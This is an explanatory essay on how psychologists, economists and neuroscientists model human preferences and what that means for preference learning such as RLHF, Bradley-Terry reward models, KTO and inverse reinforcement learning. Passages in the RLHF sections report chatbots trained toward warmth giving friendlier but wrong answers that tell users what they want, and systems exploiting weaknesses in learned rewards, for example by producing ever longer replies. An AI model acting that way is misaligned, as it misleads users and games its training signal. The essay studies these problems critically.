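# The psychological form of human preferences and what it means for machines that learn them

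## How a human judgement becomes a learned preference

Preference learning means using people's choices, ratings, behaviour or words to fit a model of what they prefer. Developers of AI systems use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good result, as with a chatbot's reply to a worried patient. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Psychologists and economists have long given competing accounts of what in the mind produces this ranking, and each account assigns preferences a different psychological form, meaning the mental representation and process behind them. Preference learning methods also rest on an assumption about this, usually that a person has a stable score for each option and that choices reveal the score with some noise.

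### From a click to a trained system

Suppose an annotator, who judges AI outputs so that a developer can train on her judgements, is comparing two replies to a user who asked whether the Apollo missions really landed people on the Moon. One reply says yes and calls the evidence overwhelming. The other is friendlier, but says only that opinions differ and doesn't answer the question. She chooses the friendlier one. The annotator is imaginary, but both replies appear in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), and come from a study of chatbots that researchers had retrained to sound warm.

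She may have known that the reply she chose was weaker and liked it anyway, or she may have believed it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The dataset records only the question, the winning reply and the losing reply, not her reason for choosing.

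*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used such records to train a chatbot. The company hired about 40 contractors as annotators, who ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so that nine replies gave 36 comparisons. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply to a prompt a number, to predict which reply the annotators would prefer. They then adjusted the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, until its replies earned higher numbers. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the replies in place of the annotators. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The annotators preferred the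 replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training.

A reward model needs a choice model, a rule that links what a person prefers to what the person chooses. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If reply A has score rA and reply B has score rB, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that annotators pick A 50% of the time. If they pick A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the score gap must be ln 4, about 1.39. The formula doesn't distinguish one annotator who wavers between A and B from a hundred annotators of whom twenty prefer B. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, because adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Gaps also add up, which makes the model testable. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the gap between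 A and C is 2.77, and the model must predict that A beats C 94% of the time.

Training moves the scores towards these values one comparison at a time. Each click raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. When the model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, a click for that response has a weight of 0.2 and a click against it has a weight of 0.8. Eighty clicks for it therefore balance twenty against it, and the scores stop changing.

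Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had earlier applied the same rule to simulated robots and video games, where people compared clips one or two seconds long. They treated reward as a "latent factor" behind the judgements and likened it to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. The formula alone implies that people almost never err when the gap in reward is large. They thought this was wrong and assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time, a small psychological hypothesis on which the scores depend.

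The optimisation stage can exaggerate the annotators' tastes. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot strays from its earlier behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) shows that, under the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of one reply against another are the old odds multiplied by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the chatbot used to produce two replies equally often, and four in five annotators prefer the first, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. At λ = 1 the chatbot produces the first reply four times as often as the second. At λ = 0.5 the ratio is 16 to 1, and at λ = 0.1 it is about a million to one, so the chatbot practically always gives the reply that one annotator in five did not prefer.

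Direct preference optimisation, one later variant of this pipeline, fits the chatbot directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but Rawat shows that its derivation uses the same Bradley-Terry formula.

### Learning from behaviour instead of clicks

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what people do. Given a record of someone's behaviour, it looks for the reward function that would explain it, so that a commuter's journeys take the place of an annotator's clicks. Here too the learner needs a choice model, because people do not always act for the best. The common assumption is that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

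P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward).

With β at 1, a commuter takes a route worth one unit more than another about 2.7 times as often, and a route worth two units more about 7.4 times as often. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this rule Boltzmann rationality and describes it as the most common choice model in machine learning and AI alignment. For a course of action with many steps, the reward in the exponent is the total over those steps, as in the formula in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). With two options and β = 1, the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. So the two methods, one learning from people's actions and the other from their judgements, make the same assumption about people.

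The inferred preference depends heavily on what the learner assumes about how people choose, because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller choosing between two train routes, one of which is slightly faster provided she misses no connection. If she takes the slower route, she may be allowing for her own mistakes. A learner that assumes near-optimal choice could conclude that she likes the slower route for its own sake, and recommend it even when someone else is managing the connections.

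### Three claims about the score

An engineer can use all of these methods without believing anything about minds. But people often use the word "reward" to cover three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim about the data is that a score can summarise people's choices, and the evidence supports it fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose judgements had gone into the training. Two annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. A single number per reply therefore predicts an unseen annotator's choice nearly as well as another annotator's judgement does. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes choose in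 a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of scores makes all three choices more likely than their opposites.

Success in predicting people's choices with such a score is only weak evidence that the mind computes one. The score that the OpenAI reward model learned summarises the pooled choices of about 40 people, so it could not have existed in any one person's mind. Each contractor might still have had a private score, but showing this would require evidence other than the fit of a pooled model, such as how long the choices took or whether they changed when the question changed.

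The remaining claim is that a machine should pursue the score, and measuring people's choices can't settle whether it should. Even the OpenAI team collected training judgements that didn't match its own priorities. It told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The team also states that its procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its annotators and researchers, and doesn't claim to have captured human values at large. Even a perfect reading of a score in our annotator's brain wouldn't tell us whether she, or the user who asked about the Moon, is better off with a chatbot that maximises it.

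This confusion is easy because the same words have several meanings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that AI researchers use "reward" to mean the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological signal that drives learning, or a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert finds the same problem with "value", which means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in discussions of alignment.

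### "As if" models and models of the process

A harbour master can predict high water from a tide table fitted to years of local records. The table is calculated as if the tide were a sum of regular waves. It does not describe how water moves through the harbour, and it does not need to while the harbour stays the same. If engineers build a breakwater, the table may fail, while a model of the flow could still predict high water.

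An "as if" model of choice treats people's choices as if they came from comparing scores, without implying that people actually compare them. A process model describes steps that are supposed to take place in the person, in which some operation combines particular features to produce a choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, reads the Bradley-Terry model in the first way, as a local approximation that does not imply human values are "literally scalar or logistic". Similarly, the theorems of decision theory that justify utility functions start from an orderly ranking and show only that numbers can represent it. RLHF is often interpreted more strongly, with the score coming first and generating the preference, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

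The difference has no practical effect while a system chooses only among options like those the annotators judged. Reinforcement learning goes beyond those options because it searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose that in all the comparisons so far the warm replies were also the accurate ones, and that they beat cold, inaccurate replies 80% of the time. To match that rate, the reward model must score the warm, accurate replies 1.39 higher. Attributing that gap entirely to accuracy, entirely to warmth, or half to each gives the same predictions for the existing data. But if the chatbot then produces a warm, false reply and the alternative is cold and true, the false reply should win 20% of the time under the accuracy reading, 80% under the warmth reading, and 50% under the even split. The existing comparisons are consistent with all three predictions. This is an example of a general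 result, reported by Rawat, that comparisons determine differences in reward only within the range of responses they cover. Knowing which reply won doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, since, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the training objective fits the winner and leaves out which qualities decided the choice.

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same content and trained five language models to imitate them. The probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. They also trained two of the models on cold rewrites, and those versions did about as well as the originals or better. The experiment shows that a system pushed towards warmth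 can produce replies that are warm and wrong, and the readings of the reward model disagree about such replies. It doesn't show that annotators' clicks cause the loss of accuracy, because no annotator compared replies in this training.

If the chatbot has started producing warm falsehoods, the developer can try to correct the scores by collecting more comparisons that include them. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback throughout training stopped their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, and this may be enough for tasks in which people can quickly see what went wrong. It helps less with our annotator. If she clicked on the friendly Moon reply because she enjoys friendliness and does not mind vagueness, further clicks will measure that taste more precisely. If she took the friendly tone as a sign that the reply was true, further clicks will repeat the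 mistake, and the reward model will become more confident in a preference she would disown on learning the facts. The clicks are identical in both cases, but the process behind them differs, and so does the remedy. In the second case the developer should change the elicitation, the procedure for asking her, for instance by giving her a way to check the claim. McVerry reports research showing that verification tools can make users more sceptical of what a chatbot tells them.

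### The rival accounts and how to test them

The account closest to current practice is that the annotator has a utility function, a stable assignment of numbers to options, and clicks on the reply with the higher number, with occasional slips. A second account is that her brain gathers noisy evidence for each reply until one is far enough ahead, so the time she takes is informative as well as her choice. Her preference may also come from learned association, where friendly phrasing attracts her because it has gone with good outcomes in her past. She may be following a heuristic, a simple rule that uses only part of the information, such as picking the longer reply. Or she may reason in words and reach her preference as the conclusion of an argument she could state. Finally, she may have had no preference until she saw the question, and have formed one from whatever the wording and layout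 drew her attention to.

Some of these accounts are compatible, and the same person may judge poems by one process and medical advice by another. We can compare the accounts by what each says goes into the process (the whole reply, one feature of it, the annotator's history, or the wording of the question) and what comes out (a ranking, a number, a response time, or a reason). We can also ask what a learner would get wrong if one account were true and it assumed another.

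*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may prefer a longer reply because it appears more helpful. If she is only following the rule "take the longer one", her choice depends on length and doesn't show how strongly she prefers one reply to the other. A learner that assumes she has a utility function will still find a score that fits her choices, and that score will rise with length. Reinforcement learning will then produce replies longer than any she has seen, as if she wanted them.

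## Preferences as a utility function

Rewarding a chatbot for length would do no harm if annotators really valued every extra sentence. That could be true if each annotator had a utility function, as economists usually assume. Economists asked what conditions a person's choices must meet for such a function to exist, rather than studying how the person thinks. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the answer that most later work builds on.

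### What the utility theorem proves

Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
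- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she gave each outcome a number, called a utility, and took the lottery with the highest expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

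Suppose a traveller prefers a week in Lisbon to a week in Leeds, and Leeds to staying at home. We can set the utility of Lisbon at 1 and of home at 0. If she is indifferent between Leeds for certain and a 60% chance of Lisbon with home otherwise, Leeds has a utility of 0.6. We can use these numbers to predict choices she has not yet made. An even chance of Lisbon or Leeds has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so she must prefer it to a 75% chance of Lisbon with home otherwise. This prediction relies mainly on the independence axiom, which lets us replace Leeds with its equivalent gamble inside a larger gamble.

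The 0.6 represents only an indifference. A traveller who always follows her sister's advice could satisfy the axioms as well as one who feels exactly 0.6 units of desire for Leeds. Whether anything in the brain resembles a utility is a question for neuroscience. The scale is also partly arbitrary, since utilities of 0, 60 and 100 would predict the same choices as 0, 0.6 and 1. Only the ratios of the gaps between utilities have meaning, and they describe the odds a traveller would accept.

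In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert writes that the theorem gives designers a theoretical justification for building reward functions, but that it rests on assumptions that may not hold in RLHF. For instance, annotators' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while the model treats each label as independent. Annotators also compare finished replies and rarely lotteries over replies, so their choices don't test the theorem's continuity and independence axioms. The gaps between a reward model's scores come from how often annotators disagree, whereas the gaps between utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem come from the odds a person accepts, and the two need not match.

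### How consistent people are

Economists can test part of the theory without lotteries over holidays. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she likes the first at least as much. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions among such choices. If a chain of choices reveals that she likes x at least as much as y, she must not buy y when x costs less than y. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices on ordinary budgets satisfies GARP, some utility function would produce those choices.

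Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such a test with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer chose one round, and the participant received a euro for every four points from that round.

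Suppose in one round she could have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or any mixture on the line between those limits, and she took 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits were 50 blue and 100 red, and she took 40 blue and 20 red. Her choices contradict each other, because each time the allocation she chose in the other round would have used only 80% of her budget. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, the two allocations are also the same gamble, and both times she chose the more expensive version. The contradiction disappears only if we shrink her budgets to 80%, so her score on Afriat's index is 0.8. A score of 1 means no contradictions.

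Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random. About 23% of the real participants had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher also had 15–19% more household wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other differences.

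People's choices are therefore far more orderly than random ones, and a scalar model is a sensible first guess. But the test is lenient. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, even when blue is more expensive, passes perfectly because her choices maximise blue points. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's data with the colours swapped. The swap should make no difference when the accounts are equally likely to pay, but the average score fell to 0.733. Choi and colleagues also warn that people may pass by following a simple rule to cope with a hard problem, in which case their choices may not reveal their true preferences.

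If high scores came from a general habit of consulting one's utilities carefully, people who scored well in one setting should tend to score well in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They scored the customers' consistency on 22 budget choices like the Dutch ones and on 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but individual customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

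The supermarket average also overstates how consistent the shoppers were. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares among her own budgets 10,000 times and tested whether her real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the usual 5% threshold, 77% of people passed in the experiment and only 23% in the supermarket. Habit may be part of the reason. A household that always splits its food money the same way, with a third going to meat, for example, satisfies GARP whatever the prices are, and shuffling its months changes nothing. The missing correlation makes a consistency score poor evidence for a utility function in the head, but it doesn't prove that shoppers lack stable preferences, because shopping data are noisier than experimental data and vary with seasons and discounts.

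### The Allais choices

GARP does not test the independence axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom. We can describe both choices using a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
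| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Asked to choose between A and B, many people take A, the certain million. Asked to choose between C and D, many of the same people take D. With u for utility and amounts in millions, preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), and so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

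0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

No utilities satisfy both. In the table, tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under independence they should not affect either choice. The other tickets offer the same choice in both cases. Someone who chooses A and D can still have a complete and transitive ranking of the four lotteries, but that ranking can't come from averaging utilities.

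Chen and colleagues note that some economists attribute part of the Allais pattern to noise or error. The Boltzmann rule, the usual choice model in inverse reinforcement learning, already allows for noise, but not of a kind that can produce this pattern. The gap in expected utility between A and B equals the gap between C and D, so the rule predicts that the same share of people will choose A as choose C. If 65% chose A and 35% chose C, no combination of utilities and a single noise level would fit. The noise would have to differ between the two questions, and the learner would then need a theory of what makes a question noisy.

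### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe such choices. In their account people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and not as final amounts of wealth. A loss has more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 has these formulas, with parameters estimated from their participants' median choices:

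v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

A coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 gains $25 on average. The value of the win is 150^0.88, about 82, and the value of the loss is −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −129. The weights for a probability of one half are 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss. The gamble's total value is 0.42 × 82 − 0.45 × 129, or about −24, so the person turns it down.

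The weighting function also accounts for the Allais choices. Raising the chance of a gain from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.009. The same one-percentage-point increase therefore matters about ten times as much when it makes the gain certain.

Prospect theory is still a scalar theory, because it gives each option one number. It is hard to apply when a machine learns from people's choices, because the choices don't record the reference point. A pay offer of $50,000 is a gain to someone who expected $40,000 and a loss to someone who expected $60,000, and describing the same outcome differently can also move the reference point. It has also long been unclear what the formulas describe. People may really hate losses more than they enjoy gains, or they may find gambles hard to value and use shortcuts whose results happen to fit the curves.

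### Tastes or responses to complexity?

Oprea (2024) devised a way to separate the two in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*. He showed people sets of 100 boxes with money in them, for example 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer paid the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, it paid the average of all the boxes, here $22.50, for certain. Participants valued each set in dollars by working through a list of choices between the set and increasing sums of money. The description and the arithmetic were the same in both versions, but a mirror carries no risk, so valuing it at anything other than its average loses money.

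The 1992 formulas predict that people will value a 10% chance of $25 at about $3.70, above its average payment of $2.50, and a 90% chance at about $17, well below its average of $22.50. Both deviations reverse for losses, and psychologists call these four results the fourfold pattern. Oprea's 184 main participants showed the pattern for lotteries, as expected, and showed it 97% as strongly for mirrors. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Participants who strayed further from the average with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (a correlation of 0.68), and three quarters of all participants reported using the same or a similar strategy for both. Oprea concludes that much of what economists interpret as taste for risk is a mistake people make because complicated objects are hard to add up, and that policy shouldn't treat it as a preference.

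Others blame the experiment. On the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn reports that 75% of participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the remaining 25%, the median participant valued mirrors at their average and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. He adds that careless answers can look like the fourfold pattern. A person who picks a row at random will on average land near the middle of the list, which is too high for a prospect worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu) gives the full re-analysis. Another comment, *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms*, finds that 55% of subjects valued a mirror with 90 boxes of $25 below one with only 10, and that those who avoided this error came much closer to the correct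 values.

Oprea answers in *Reply to Data Colada* that the questions were there to train participants, who had to correct each error before moving on and made fewer errors as they went. He adds that the mean valuation of mirrors still deviates in the direction of prospect theory when he drops everyone who made any error. Both sides can be right, because a median describes the typical careful participant, while a mean also reflects a minority with large errors. Oprea also argues that careless or simplified answering is what he built the mirrors to measure. Evidence from simpler yes-or-no choices is divided. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors and lotteries nearly alike, while Data Colada cites one by George Wu in which people treated them very differently.

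The critics are more convincing on the narrower question. If the people who understood the task best price mirrors correctly and lotteries incorrectly, the experiment can't show that the fourfold pattern has nothing to do with risk. But the critics' result doesn't establish a taste for risk either, because a shortcut that people use only for probabilities would also produce it. Oprea's results also raise a concern for anyone who collects valuations, because replacing the list of rows with another standard method of eliciting a price changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

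The answer matters for a system acting on someone's behalf. Suppose a savings assistant learns that its user would refuse the $150-or-$100 coin toss. If she refuses because she hates losing money, the assistant should keep her away from such gambles. If she refuses because she miscalculated, she might thank it for pointing out the average gain. A learner that fits the prospect-theory formulas to her choices will predict them equally well in either case, but the fit won't distinguish between the two reasons.

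### What a single score leaves out

Scoring replies assumes completeness, the axiom that for any two options, either one is preferred or they are equally good. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger, so a system that scores every reply also ranks every pair. But some pairs may have no ranking. Suppose a user asks for feedback on her first novel, and annotators can't say whether a candid reply or an encouraging one is better. Then someone corrects a typo in the encouraging reply. If the two replies had been equally good, the correction should have made the encouraging one better, but the annotators still can't choose. Philosophers call such options incommensurable or, more strictly, incomparable.

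Suppose annotators who are forced to choose split 50–50 between the candid reply and either version of the encouraging one, but prefer the corrected version to the uncorrected one 95% of the time. No scores fit all of these figures. With equal amounts of data for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts that the corrected reply beats the candid one 66% of the time, and that the candid one beats the uncorrected one 66% of the time. The annotators showed neither of these preferences, and for the one they did show, the model predicts 79% instead of 95%.

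These annotators may have a ranking and merely be unsure of it, which a learner could test by giving them more time and information. If that doesn't help, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option several numbers, or a range, instead of one number. For example, a system could score replies separately for candour, encouragement and polish, and rank one above another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The corrected version would then rank above the uncorrected one, but neither would be ranked against the candid reply. This describes the annotators better, but the chatbot still has to write something, so the developer needs a further rule for unranked cases, perhaps to offer both replies or ask the user which kind she wants. Annotators also need a way to record "I can't compare these" separately from "these are equally good". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues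 still regard scalar rewards as suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another.

Ordinal feedback, such as a ranking, also leaves out how much a person prefers one option to another. Cardinal feedback includes this. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives the right medicine dose in one answer but a clumsy heading in another, while a second version gives the wrong dose but a neat heading. If 95% of annotators prefer the right dose and 95% prefer the neat heading, both Bradley-Terry gaps are 2.94 and the versions tie, even though almost any user would think the dose matters far more.

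Whitfill and Slocum (2025) generalize this problem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proving that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can reliably identify the model people would most prefer. People waver more when options are close, so choice frequencies can indicate strength of preference, but only if all comparisons are equally noisy. A neat heading wins by a large margin because everyone can see the difference, while a corrected dose might win by a small one because few annotators know the right dose.

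To measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked them how much they would pay for the better one, and report that training with these judgements improved results. Another method, based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, is to offer gambles. We could ask someone what chance of a wrong dose she would accept to get rid of the clumsy heading. But Oprea's experiment and the dispute over it show that such numbers can be unreliable, since prices changed with the method of asking and many people priced ten good boxes above ninety. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has. Cardinal feedback contains information about the strength of preferences that ordinal feedback lacks, but developers who collect it should first check that people give higher prices to plainly better things.

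### KTO and its psychological pedigree

In 2024, prospect theory entered AI training directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, in *KTO*, named a training method after Kahneman and Tversky. It needs no pairs of replies, only a label for each reply as desirable or undesirable. Let r be the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become since training began, and let z be a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted on average. Training then tries to raise

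λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable reply, and λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable one,

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β sets how quickly the curve flattens and the two λ weights set how much desirable and undesirable replies count. Making a desirable reply more probable counts as a gain relative to z, and gains matter less as they grow.

In the researchers' own tests, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs. This is weak evidence about human psychology, because KTO's formula leaves out much of prospect theory. It replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power curve with a logistic curve, partly because the logistic curve is easier to optimise. It has no probability weighting, and its default weights for gains and losses are equal, so by default it has no loss aversion either. Most importantly, its gains and losses are changes in a reply's probability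 under the model, which annotators never see or feel.

The method might work for ordinary engineering reasons. Single labels are easier to collect than pairs. The flat ends of the curve also limit the influence of examples that are very hard for the model to fit, some of which are probably mislabelled. An engineer could have chosen the same curve for that reason alone, without knowing about prospect theory. To test whether annotators judge replies against a reference point, researchers would have to vary the reference, for instance by showing a very good or very bad reply beforehand. They could then check whether a model with a reference point predicts the next judgements better than one without.

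### Utility as an idealisation or a norm

Defenders of utility theory can accept nearly all of this. Some treat utility as an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics, that is wrong in detail but accurate enough to be useful. The Dutch scores support this view within limits, since most people's choices were much closer to consistency than random ones. But an idealisation is good only where its errors stay small, and reinforcement learning soon reaches cases where no one has checked how well utility fits.

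Others defend the axioms as norms for how we should choose. On this view, the Allais chooser has made a mistake that she might correct if she saw the ticket table. They usually argue that inconsistency costs money. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could charge her for each swap until she has her original item back and less money. Choi and colleagues use this argument to justify treating consistency as a measure of decision quality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that rational agents need not satisfy all the axioms. For example, a person with gaps in her ranking can protect herself by refusing any series of trades that would leave her with something worse than she had at the start.

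Even if the norm survives that objection, it supports much of the critics' case against preference learning. If utility describes what an annotator would prefer after correcting her mistakes, her current clicks are only evidence about it, and a method that fits them directly is learning the wrong thing. The axioms also don't determine what the corrected preferences are. Someone who chose A and D can become consistent by switching from A to B or from D to C. Both changes satisfy all four axioms, but the first leaves her gambling for five million and the second leaves her settling for one million.

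## Preferences as a running comparison in the brain

If a person's brain held a utility for each outcome, we could in principle measure it directly instead of inferring it from inconsistent choices. Neuroscientists have looked for such utilities, mostly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices. They varied the offers from two units of juice A against one of juice B to one unit of A against ten of B. A monkey's choices reveal an exchange rate between the juices. Suppose it prefers one unit of A to three of B, prefers five of B to one of A, and has no consistent preference between one of A and four of B. One unit of A is then worth four of B to this monkey, and the researchers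 can look for neurons whose firing tracks that value rather than the volume of juice.

Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, and others tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose. In our example, a neuron of the second kind would fire equally whether the monkey chose one unit of A or four units of B, although the taste and volume differ. Other neurons responded to which juice the monkey had chosen. None of these responses depended on whether A appeared on the left or the right, so the signals seemed to reflect the juices rather than the monkey's movements.

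Brain imaging suggests something similar in people. According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Chib and colleagues found an area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex where activity tracked how much people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard described. A program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could estimate the value of the lotteries people heard, and training on the auditory trials worked for the lotteries they saw. Neuroscientists call a shared scale of value like this a common currency.

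Overlap of this kind is consistent with a common currency but doesn't prove there is one. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that a better reward also draws more attention and causes more arousal. An experiment that uses only rewards therefore can't separate how good an option is from how much it matters. Punishments can help separate the two, because a painful shock matters a great deal but is bad.

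### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that these signals may not be values. By a value they mean a number that measures an item's worth on one scale for all goods and doesn't depend on what else is on offer. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it has to, but deny that it normally uses them to choose.

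In recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, some fire less, and most show no relationship to value. Hayden and Niv note that we would expect the same mixture if the neurons encoded only the identity of each juice. With only three or four juices in an experiment, some neurons would happen to fire most for the best one and others for the worst.

Hayden and Niv also cite recordings that Tremblay and Schultz published in 1999. Neurons responded weakly to juice B when the alternative was a better juice, and strongly to the same juice when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv interpret this as a record of preference. If the signal already reflects which option is better, the brain can't be using it to work out which is better.

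The most basic difficulty is that researchers can measure value only through choices. To show that a neuron encodes value and not preference, they would need a case where the two differ, and no one has a measure of value that would reveal one. Hayden and Niv suggest two tests that would come close. The first is to check whether responses reflect the sum of two rewards. If two pictures each promise 0.1 ml of juice, a value neuron should respond to the new pair as it does to a single picture that promises 0.2 ml. In 2021 they knew of no one who had tried this. The second is to change someone's preference without changing the goods, for example through repeated exposure, and check that the signal stays the same. They report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change when researchers shift preferences this way.

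As an alternative, they propose that the brain learns directly which action to take. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that learns this way may end up always pressing the third lever, with a strength of 1 for that lever and 0 for the others. It chooses perfectly, but these strengths don't record that the fourth lever is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

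### Replies from the value side

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that a neuron's response to one juice usually stayed the same when they changed the other juice on offer. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this result but say that most findings show the opposite.

Some of the disagreement may come from normalisation, the rescaling of an option's value signal according to the other options available. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes one form, in which neurons adapt to the range of amounts on offer. Suppose a monkey is offered 0 to 2 units of juice A and 0 to 10 of juice B, and each juice has neurons that use their full firing range. Two units of A then produce as much firing as ten of B. If the brain compared these signals directly, the monkey would treat one unit of A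 as worth five of B whatever its tastes, and cutting the maximum offer of B to 4 would make one unit of A worth two of B. In the experiments, changing the range did not shift the monkeys' preferences, so a later step in the circuit must correct for the rescaling. Because a signal can change with context while preferences stay the same, relative firing is weaker evidence of relative value.

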